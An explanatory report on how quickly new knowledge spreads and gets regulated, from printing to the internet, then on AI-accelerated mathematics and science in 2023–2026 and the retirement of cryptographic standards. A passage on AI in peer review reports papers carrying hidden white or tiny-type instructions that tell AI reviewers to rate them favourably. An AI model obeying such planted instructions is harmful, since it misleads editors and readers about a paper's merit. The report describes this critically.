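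Much of printing's 29-year delay was the time presses took to spread. The early printing cities got their first press in 1476 on average, and Cologne's penalties for heretical books came three years later. Once presses were common, the authorities may have reacted about as fast as modern ones. The US Congress took 3.5 years from the internet's commercial opening to its first lasting restriction on online content.

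### How economists estimate adoption lags

Five famous cases are a poor guide to technology in general, but economists have measured adoption lags for many more technologies. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found an average lag of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), added mobile networks, wind and solar power and electric cars, and found an average of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. The three studies use closely related methods and overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence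 than three independent results would be.

Few countries recorded when they first used a telephone or steamship, so the economists infer the date from later quantities. They plot, for example, the logarithm of the number of telephones relative to national income. The curves for different countries have roughly the same shape, steep at first and then flatter, but their positions differ. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means the country uses it less even after many years, which economists call a lower intensity of use.

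In simplified form, the curve is

y = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

where y is the logarithm of the amount in use, t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The constant a sets the intensity of use, and bt is a steady trend. The last term rises quickly just after a technology arrives and slowly later on, so the steepness of the curve reveals D. Suppose that someone invented a technology in 1900, that c is 1, and that one country adopted it after 10 years and another after 40. Between 1950 and 1960, the early country goes from 40 years of experience to 50, and the last term raises its use by 25 per cent. The late country goes from 10 years to 20, and its use doubles. The full model also allows for the effect of income on demand.

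Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), in an earlier version of the 2017 paper, compared two pairs of countries. Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships is 131 years behind Britain's, while Vietnam's curve for personal computers is only 11 years behind America's. But relative to income, America's curve for computers is about five times as high as Vietnam's, while Britain's curve for ships is only about 2.5 times as high as Indonesia's.

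These estimates are rough. Fink and colleagues could use only 57 per cent of theirs. The rest were either statistically imprecise or implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. A few of the estimates they kept still put adoption several years before invention.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
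| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Newer technologies have generally arrived sooner after their invention. In Fink and colleagues' data, the lag is about 1.1 per cent shorter for each later year of invention, so a technology invented a century after another takes about a third as long to arrive.

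Part of this fall is unavoidable, because a network that opened in 2009 can't have an adoption lag of 40 years in data that end in 2023, and countries that have yet to adopt it don't appear. Operators of 4G could also reuse many of the masts from earlier mobile networks. Solar power and electric cars have long lags despite fairly recent start dates. The choice of start date is also debatable. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric cars were on sale around 1900. They date the internet from 1983, when ARPANET switched to TCP/IP. Counting from ARPANET's first computer in 1969 would lengthen its lag from 6 years to 20.

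Countries also differ in how intensively they use a technology once it arrives. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones. Comin and Mestieri put the figure for non-Western countries at 47 per cent, and found that over two centuries the gap in arrival dates narrowed while the gap in intensity widened. Developing economies seem to be ahead on 4G, at 135 per cent of the advanced level, but that figure includes everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they have a phone. Nearly everyone in the world lives within reach of a mobile network, but about a quarter of people are still offline.

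The technology seems to matter more than the country. Technology alone accounts for 58 per cent of the variation in Fink and colleagues' lags, and country alone accounts for 28 per cent. But *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that countries ranked in much the same order for each of about 115 technologies.

None of these averages measures regulation or changes in professional standards. Of the five cases here, Fink and colleagues measure adoption time only for the internet. The 41-year average is therefore comparable only with the adoption lags in the first table, and only loosely, because it covers many countries, including very poor ones, while most of the dates in the table come from places that adopted early.

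### The 17 years from research to practice

Health policy writers often say that medical research takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few were comparable, because they used different start and end points.

Three studies arrived at 17 years, but *How long does biomedical research take?* (2015) notes that they measured different parts of the process. One traced research on newborn care back through four generations of citations. Another measured the time from discovering a drug to selling it. In Morris and colleagues' table, 17 years is the top of that study's range, and 12 is in the middle.

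Only the third, by Balas and Boren (2000), ended with doctors putting research into practice. Balas and Boren reached their total by adding up the results of separate studies, each of a different stage. One stage took 6 to 13 years, so the total ranges from 17 to 23 years.

The estimated return on research depends on the lag assumed. Economists who assumed a 17-year lag estimated that British research on heart disease earned a return of 9 per cent a year in better health. The return would be 13 per cent with a 10-year lag and 6 per cent with a 25-year lag.

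An average delay also leaves out treatments that spread too soon. Doctors widely gave lidocaine to heart-attack patients as a precaution for 25 years without evidence that it helped. Clot-dissolving drugs had good evidence to support them, but took six years after a favorable review to become a standard recommendation. The 17-year figure can't be compared with the 20 to 30 years surgeons needed for antisepsis to show that medicine has sped up, because the two figures cover different parts of the process.

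### Visible benefits and threatened incumbents

People seem to adopt knowledge faster when they can see that it works. Buyers could compare the prices of printed and handwritten books, and physicists saw fission on their instruments the same day. Surgeons could not see germs, and antisepsis took decades to become routine. Americans took to the web within a few years, but encryption, which visitors barely notice, took 17 years to become the default on half of the most popular sites.

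Visibility explains the response to recombinant DNA less well. Modified soybeans offered shoppers no obvious benefit on either side of the Atlantic, but only Europeans rejected them. It explains the response to nitrous oxide even less well, since surgeons ignored the gas for more than 40 years. Visibility also did little to speed up rules on fission. The world saw what an atomic bomb could do in August 1945, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force nearly 25 years later.

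Resistance from threatened incumbents is a less reliable explanation for slow use. The best example is the Ottoman religious scholars and scribes, although a shortage of buyers may explain the delay in printing there just as well. In Europe, the Catholic Church had the most to lose from printing but was still an early customer of the printers. The explanation fails for antisepsis, which surgeons adopted slowly even though it promised them more paying patients. Fission can't test it because no established profession stood to lose its living.

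Incumbents often sped up rule-making. Church authorities were punishing printers by 1479, long before Luther, and copyright owners got a law for the web within four years of its commercial opening. Recombinant DNA is the exception, because the biologists who proposed the first rule were restricting their own work.

### Electric motors and the cost of reorganizing work

New knowledge may also spread slowly because people must retrain and rearrange their work to benefit from it. The best-known example is the electrification of factories. Steam engines still supplied about 80 per cent of the power for driving machinery around 1900, according to Devine (1983). Electric motors supplied 78 per cent by 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory.

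The economic historian Paul David explained why this took so long, and David and Wright (1999) develop his explanation in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. At first, many owners kept the shafts and belts and used each electric motor to turn a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. They gained much more from giving every machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant.

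Such a factory usually had to be built new, and an owner whose old one still worked would lose money by replacing it. Many waited until the 1920s, when investment in new plants was high. For about thirty years before then, output in American manufacturing had grown less than 1 per cent a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929 the difference was more than 5 per cent a year, and productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

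David's account became a standard answer to the productivity puzzle of the 1980s, when American firms were buying many computers but economists could find little effect on productivity. On this view, computers would raise productivity only after firms had reorganized around them, as factories had done with electric motors.

Reorganization explains only part of the 45 years. Electricity became much cheaper after 1914 as large regional power stations replaced small private ones. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and by the early 1920s real industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Expensive labour gave owners another reason to redesign their factories. David and Wright attribute the surge in productivity to these changes together.

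The reorganization argument fits printing, a new trade whose founders had no old workshops to scrap. It also fits surgery, where surgeons had to change their instruments, dressings and habits, and internet protocols, where everyone must support both the old and new versions during a change. Building the atomic bomb required huge new factories and took only six and a half years, but the government paid and nobody had to abandon a plant that still worked.

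Retraining did not delay recombinant DNA much either, since safety training became routine within about eight years. The clearest failure is Semmelweis's handwashing. It required little more than a basin of chlorine solution and a few minutes, but his successors did not keep it up properly.

### Planck's principle

Perhaps experienced people seldom change their minds, so a profession changes only as new members replace old ones. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Historians call this Planck's principle.

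In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested whether older British scientists were slower to accept evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The few who still rejected evolution after 1869 were, on average, almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. But among the large majority who had accepted it by then, age made no difference to how quickly they did so. Most British scientists had changed their minds within ten years, much too soon for the deaths of older opponents to explain the change.

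The acceptance of the theory that the continents move contradicts Planck's principle more strongly. Among 96 North American earth scientists, those who adopted the theory by 1963, when most of their colleagues still rejected it, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. This is plausibly because senior scientists risked less by supporting an unpopular idea. Younger scientists became more likely than older ones to adopt the theory only once it was respectable.

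In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested the effect of deaths directly by comparing the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived. After a death, the dead scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with them published 8.6 per cent more. Many of these outsiders came from other fields and drew on different earlier work. Their increase was largest, at about 38 per cent, among papers that ended up in the top 1 per cent by citations.

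These outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the stars, apparently not because the stars controlled grants or journals. In some fields, the star's close collaborators later kept newcomers out.

This result supports a weaker claim than Planck's. It shows that a leader's death can change who works on a subject, but the newcomers were not necessarily young, and they contributed to ordinary progress rather than a scientific revolution. Azoulay and colleagues accept that earlier tests of Planck's claim on scientific revolutions found little support for it, and they warn against applying their findings to sciences that are organized differently.

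Age affects the kind of work scientists produce. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study of 12.5 million researchers in which younger ones more often displaced established ideas and older ones more often combined existing ideas in new ways. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* reports that biomedical research teams were most likely to try newer ideas when they had a young first author and a more experienced last author.

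Fission and recombinant DNA clearly don't fit Planck's claim that new scientific ideas prevail because their opponents die and a younger generation grows up with them. Physicists accepted fission within weeks, and biologists took up recombinant DNA within a few years. Antisepsis fits better because it took 20 to 30 years to gain acceptance and Lister's students did much of the teaching, but many established surgeons had tried it within two years.

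Turnover explains more about the general public. Among Americans aged 65 and over, internet use rose from 14 per cent in 2000 to 89 per cent in 2026, but these are almost entirely different people. The youngest of the 2000 group would now be 91. Many of today's older users were already online in 2000, when the youngest of them were 39. Others must have learned later, since barely half of all American adults were online then.

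### Chokepoints and existing authority

Having a chokepoint, such as a scarce material that could be controlled, did not decide how soon rules came. Biologists had no such material, yet they agreed to their moratorium eight months after Cohen and Boyer's paper. Fission had the best chokepoint of the five cases, but its main treaty took 31 years.

Chokepoints had more effect on whether people obeyed. Inspectors can watch the few plants that enrich uranium, and regulators can watch the few companies that hold most social media accounts. Nobody could watch every printer in Europe or every doctor in a private house.

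The 1974 moratorium is again the exception. Scientists observed it even where they did not depend on NIH grants, though only for seven months.

An existing body with authority can speed the response if the people in charge are convinced. The NIH had an advisory committee ready to meet the day after Asilomar, and Breit used his position at the National Research Council to write to editors in 1940. Nobody was responsible for the whole early internet, and its first rule took 17 years.

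Authority and organization were not enough in two of the cases. In the germ theory case, Semmelweis's superior had all the authority he needed but did not believe the figures. In the printing case, the Church was far better organized than any biological committee and still could not stop Luther's pamphlets. Section 230 came quickly without a specialized regulator, but it only removed a legal risk, which is easier than supervising anyone.

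### Disasters and rival states

The first rules for recombinant DNA were among the quickest, and they came without a disaster. In other cases, a disaster was not enough. Childbed fever killed women for decades after Semmelweis had shown how to prevent much of it, and American industrial accidents killed thousands of workers a year for forty years or more before the states passed compensation laws.

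Those deaths came one or two at a time in many places. People seem to respond faster to a sudden, concentrated loss than to a larger one spread over years. Cholera killed about 8,600 people in Hamburg in a single epidemic, and the city had its filters working the next year. The Morris worm disrupted the internet for two days, and the Defense Department set up an emergency team within about two weeks.

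Having a remedy nearly ready also helps. Hamburg had begun building its filters before the epidemic. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (2020) considered why a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. The first COVID-19 vaccines received emergency approval in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But researchers had been experimenting with messenger RNA, the basis of the first vaccine approved in Britain, for about thirty years, and the emergency shortened the last stage of that work.

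The evidence that rivalry between states affected the pace is strongest for fission, where rivalry sped up weapons development and made international control harder. Fear of Germany drove the American bomb project, fear of the United States drove the Soviet one, and mutual distrust helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Rivals can still agree when they share an interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries.

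The other cases offer little evidence that rivalry between states set the pace. Competition among European rulers made censorship easier to evade, as one would expect, but half of American adults were online by 2000 without any race between governments. British and German surgeons adopted Lister's method at different speeds for reasons unrelated to national power. Biologists agreed on their moratorium during the Cold War, although the Soviet government secretly kept developing germ weapons.

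### How many people had to act

Comparisons within a case are more informative than comparisons between cases, because the knowledge and the period stay roughly the same. Maternity hospitals made antisepsis routine in the 1880s, but many of the people who attended home births were still careless about it in the 1930s. The United States passed its atomic secrecy law in 7.5 years, while the treaty on the spread of nuclear weapons took 31. American agencies divided responsibility for biotechnology in less than 13 years, while European governments were still arguing over genetically modified crops after 41. On the internet, programmers posted fixes within two days for the flaws that the Morris worm exploited, but a new version of the Internet Protocol reaches only about half of users 28 years after engineers standardized it.

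In each pair, the slow change required many more people or governments to act separately. This also helps explain why the 1974 moratorium came quickly, since only a small field had to agree. But small numbers were not enough for the 1939 secrecy plan, which involved only a few laboratories and collapsed when one refused, or for Semmelweis's rule, which needed the cooperation of only one clinic.

These tests support four causes reasonably well. Visible benefits speed up use, and the cost of replacing things that still work slows down professions and industries. Rules take longer when many separate parties must act, and they hold better where there is a chokepoint. An existing authority or a disaster helps only under certain conditions. The evidence that rivalry between states affects the pace comes mainly from fission, and the evidence that incumbents delay use is weak.

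Even this much may be wrong, because with only five cases a useless explanation can look good by chance. Suppose that seven proposed causes had no effect, and that a coin toss decided whether each was present in each case. There would still be about a 77 per cent chance that at least one of them would correctly sort four or more of the five cases into fast and slow. It is also harder to judge whether a real cause was present than to read a coin toss, so a historian has some freedom to decide afterwards whether, for example, the NIH counted as an authority or a chokepoint. The within-case pairs avoid some of this, but anyone who chooses them already knows which side was slow.

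## AI-accelerated research and its checking, 2023 to 2026

Surgeons took up ether and physicists accepted fission quickly because anyone who repeated the work saw the result at once. Some results of research done with AI are just as easy to confirm, but many aren't. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable language in a day, but finding out whether a new drug works takes much longer. Experiments, trials and review limit how fast proposed results become established. This limit, called the validation bottleneck, is much tighter in some fields than in others.

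### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some that are easy to find, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that if Riemann was right, mathematicians can put the tightest possible limit on the error when they estimate how many primes lie below a given number.

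On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof had no accompanying paper and consisted of 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, written in a language called Lean. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program called a kernel accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Nobody therefore had to read the whole proof.

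People still had to check that the code proved the Riemann hypothesis and not a similar statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day on four grounds. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted an exported copy that could not run hidden malicious code.

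Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished his own checks the same day with Claude's help. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the second kernel he used checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors.

Certification was this fast because most of the preparation had already been done. The statement was in the library, the checking tools existed, and a mathematics blog had published the four criteria eight days before Alpöge's announcement. The NIH's committee was similarly ready after Asilomar.

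Mathematicians knew within a day that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but a week later they still had no complete explanation of why in their own terms. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, and it had passed every check by the next day. This version was still code. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide in the style of an ordinary mathematics paper, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, and the inequality from thirteen assumptions that the guide does not prove.

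### The medallists' declaration

Mathematicians had been arguing about this since before the Riemann proof. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao 2026), published on 11 September, 25 Fields medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many branches of mathematics, but objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. A solution used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found a new idea, which others then discussed, simplified and eventually put in a textbook. The medallists think that if a company announces solutions in a rush, without a proper write-up or citations, the problem is used up and the understanding may never follow.

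The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that the standard for understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He added that an AI proof may take a whole community to interpret, as some human proofs do.

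Nguyen's reply is persuasive for a famous theorem. People began explaining the Riemann proof within a day, with help from AI. The reply is less persuasive for the hundredth most interesting result in a batch, which may not attract any volunteers to explain it. Nguyen also doesn't address the medallists' concern for students. Supervisors often choose problems to develop a student's skills, and a student gains less from a problem if a company publishes the answer first.

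### OpenAI's hundred problems

OpenAI began training an internal model on 28 August. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. The pace surprised the company's mathematicians.

OpenAI approached several prominent scholars about forming an external advisory board. The scholars instead set up an independent, unpaid group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies.

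AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* on 29 September 2026. If a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants that person to publish it in the usual way, submit it for peer review and give talks on it. For results that nobody yet understands, it asks the AI company to search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, write the proof up readably, and put it in a repository that no AI company controls. The company should also disclose the prompts, the cost and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve, and help pay for the work of understanding the results. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide who gets the money.

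The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI did not stop, and a week later it released its results with Lean versions of many of the proofs, statistics on the problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing used for an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company promised to fund workshops on the results but put the results in its own online repository while it looked for a community-run one.

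The next day the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused OpenAI of "total disregard" for the norms of research. That is an exaggeration, since the company had followed much of the technical advice, but the association was right that OpenAI had ignored the group's first request. The recommendations are addressed to any AI company whose models could affect mathematics, but they do not count as a first rule, because they bind nobody and OpenAI, whose results prompted them, followed only some of them.

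### Authorship and jobs

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, describes the system that AI has upset, in which specific authors take credit for a result and accept responsibility for its correctness. A model cannot accept responsibility, and it often fails to cite the human work it draws on. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that companies assign authorship differently, with OpenAI signing papers as a company and Anthropic listing Claude as an author.

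Quanta also reports that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some use of AI. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements. He begins with his own, disclosing that he used a chatbot to find facts and recall words but wrote all the text himself. Enforcement has been informal so far. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes opening every new paper in two fields during one week of September to look for such statements. He also planned to write politely to some of the papers' authors about their duty to report their methods.

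Even with disclosure, departments still need a way to choose whom to hire. If a model can produce a decent theorem within an hour, a list of theorems is weak evidence about the person who submits it. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose relying more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written by 32 mathematicians, also calls for universities to change what they reward, but concedes that many of the changes may put more work on faculty for a time. This extra work is the main difficulty with the proposal, because examining a candidate properly takes days rather than the minutes needed to count papers.

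### Enzymes, superbugs and a lung drug

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. About 950 Claude agents, copies of the model that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, found an enzyme system in 21 hours. Together they worked at most 20,000 hours, about as many as one person works in ten years. Human scientists still had to determine what the system does.

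Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives a well-known example of how much faster AI can propose an idea than people can confirm it. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Google DeepMind's agent Co-Scientist, which returned five explanations within two days. The one it ranked first was his team's unpublished answer, that the bugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species.

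Comparing two days with ten years overstates the agent's achievement. New Scientist reported in 2025 that Co-Scientist had access to an earlier paper by the team that already described tails taken from viruses, so part of the answer was in its input. Penadés's ten years also included the experiments, without which he could not have known that the first of the five plausible explanations was right.

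Gary Peltz of Stanford University compared Co-Scientist's drug choices with his own. He picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. A random split of the five drugs would have put both effective ones in the group of three 30 per cent of the time.

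A drug that works on cells in a dish still has to be tested in patients. On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing before approval, of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. In an earlier trial of 71 patients, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. That trial was too small and too short to show whether patients live longer or stay well. The new trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

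Insilico had chosen rentosertib as a candidate by early 2021, after about 18 months of work. If regulators approve it in 2029 or 2030, testing will have taken about nine years.

### Ten times faster discovery

Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients, two for discovery and eight for testing and approval. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, it takes 0.2 years instead of 2, and the whole path takes 0.2 + 8 = 8.2 years. Even instant discovery would leave eight years. In general, if a stage takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the new total is the old one multiplied by

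(1 − f) + f/s

With f = 0.2 and s = 10, this is 0.82. Halving the testing time alone would cut the total to six years, a much larger gain than making discovery ten times faster. Forecasts that AI will fit a century of progress into a decade therefore depend on faster testing as well.

The calculation covers only the time one successful drug takes, but the number of drugs that succeed also matters. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI picked better candidates and only eight in ten failed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs, though each would arrive no sooner. AI could also shorten the later stages by finding suitable patients or handling paperwork, but it cannot speed up a year of follow-up.

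### Backlogs of untested ideas

Producing hypotheses faster also leaves more of them waiting to be tested. Google and MIT's *AI in Science: Early Insights* surveyed 637 researchers, who reported saving about seven hours a week by using AI. Nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

Seven hours is about a sixth of a 40-hour week, but people are poor judges of how much time they save. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had actually made them 19 per cent slower. Models have improved a lot since, so AI probably does save time now, but the seven hours are still an estimate. Researchers can judge the backlog more easily, since they know what they have not tested.

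A laboratory can develop long waits for results while it still has slightly more capacity than it needs. Suppose it can test ten hypotheses a month, and that new ones arrive irregularly and take varying times to test. With eight arrivals a month, the standard formula for such a queue puts the average time from arrival to result at 1/(10 − 8), or half a month. With nine arrivals it is one month, and with 9.9 it is ten months.

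If AI raises arrivals to 20 a month, the backlog grows by 10 every month and reaches 240 after two years. A hypothesis added then would wait two years if the laboratory works through them in order. Doubling the laboratory's capacity would stop the backlog growing but would not clear it, and a new hypothesis would still wait a year.

Materials science has a much larger backlog of untested predictions. In 2023 Google DeepMind used an AI system called GNoME to predict about 380,000 stable crystals that nobody had made. The same year A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make 58 new materials in 17 days. At that rate, it would need about 300 years to try all the crystals GNoME predicted.

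A sensible laboratory tests the most promising candidates first and never tests most of the others. A backlog of untested hypotheses matters only if good ones are stuck in it, and its size doesn't show how many are good. An AI system that ranks ideas well could make the backlog both longer and less harmful.

### The load on peer reviewers

Papers also wait for review. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, cites rising submissions in that field as evidence of a widening gap between what scientists produce and what others can check. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. At three reviews per paper, the 2025 conference would need about 36,000 more reviews than the 2020 one.

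AI writing tools can't be the only cause. Submissions to NeurIPS nearly tripled between 2017 and 2020, before chatbots could write a passable paper, because the field was growing. The newer problem is that fluent writing is no longer a sign of some effort and competence. Google DeepMind says the UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted grant applicants. Interviews are harder to fake, but they cost more and may favour people who already have a reputation.

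### Whether AI can do the checking

Perhaps AI can also clear the backlog it seems to be causing. Thang Luong, who led work on Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion" and wants automated checking to become standard. Aletheia pairs a program that writes proofs with one that criticizes them in ordinary language, which helps with mathematics that nobody has yet put into Lean. In a February 2026 contest, it solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a week, the best result.

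AI also helps human reviewers. In a randomized experiment on about 20,000 reviews for ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues used an AI system to point out vague or mistaken comments to some reviewers. Of those who received this feedback, 27 per cent revised their reviews. The experiment shows that AI can improve a review, which is easier than deciding whether a paper is right.

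Replication has advanced quickly where it needs only a computer. CORE-Bench, a test from Princeton University, requires an AI agent to rerun a published paper's code and reproduce its results. The best agent completed 21 per cent of the hardest tasks in 2024, and by December 2025 a Claude model could do nearly all of them. Such checks could catch many careless errors cheaply. They can't detect a badly run or fabricated experiment, because the code will reproduce the same false numbers.

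A-Lab illustrates what can go wrong when machines also check physical experiments. It reported making 41 of its 58 target materials, using software to identify the products from X-ray measurements. Chemists who reviewed the data concluded in 2024 that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Many of the products were probably known compounds that the software had misidentified.

Authors can also manipulate an AI reviewer. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers with hidden instructions, in white or tiny type, telling AI systems to review them favourably. Many journals and conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, so those who use it do so secretly and without supervision. Google DeepMind recommends allowing AI first for objective tasks such as finding errors. This seems sensible, though the company makes the agents that reviewers would use.

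AI checkers may also all make the same mistake. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors independently, together they miss 1 per cent. Two copies of the same model may miss nearly the same 10 per cent. Lean's communities avoided this by using checkers written by different people.

Governments and companies are also trying to automate experiments. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a network of automated laboratories, and Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in their own. More robots can shorten a queue by running many experiments at once, but they help much less when each experiment depends on the previous one. If a cell culture needs three weeks to grow, ten such experiments in sequence take 30 weeks, however many robots there are.

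## Cryptography, 1976 to December 2026

Cryptography protects bank logins, private messages and software updates by relying on calculations that would take far too long to carry out. If someone discovers a fast mathematical method for one of these calculations, every device that relies on it immediately becomes vulnerable, even though nothing in the device has changed. Experts may confirm the discovery within days, but replacing the devices takes years.

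Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to agree on a secret key. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this. In public-key encryption, each person has two keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The owner can also sign a document with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The best-known system, RSA, dates from 1977, and its security depends on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a very large number. Many newer systems use elliptic curves, which give similar protection with shorter keys. A hash function, which has no key, turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. People usually sign the fingerprint instead of the whole file, so signatures can't be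 trusted if someone can produce two files with the same fingerprint.

Nobody has proved that factoring or the elliptic-curve calculation is hard, so public-key encryption rests on assumptions that new mathematics might overturn. Cryptographers trust a system mainly because many able people have tried to break it and failed. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned of this weakness three months before the events of December.

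### Retiring DES and SHA-1

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Sender and receiver share a 56-bit key, which has about 72 quadrillion possible values. Diffie and Hellman warned the same year that a machine costing about $20 million could try them all in a day. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian standards for cryptography, had already begun a competition for a successor. It approved the winner, AES, in 2001 and withdrew DES in 2005. Many banks kept their old equipment by running DES three times, a method called Triple DES, which NIST allowed until the end of 2023.

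The hash function SHA-1, which NIST published in 1995, became unsafe because of advances in mathematics rather than the predictable growth in computer speed that had made DES unsafe. Finding two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint should have taken about 2⁸⁰ steps. In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed 2⁶⁹, about 2,000 times fewer but still too many to carry out at the time. NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010, then extended the deadline to the end of 2013. Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting websites that relied on SHA-1 in January 2017. Four weeks later, Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published two different files with the same fingerprint.

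| Old system | First warning | Public break | Replacement standard | Retirement | Years from warning to retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 1998 | 2001 | 2005 | 28 |
| Triple DES | 1977 | none | 2001 | 2023 | 46 |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2017 | 2002 | 2030, planned | 25 |
| RSA and elliptic curves | 1994 | none | 2024 | 2035, under review | 41 |

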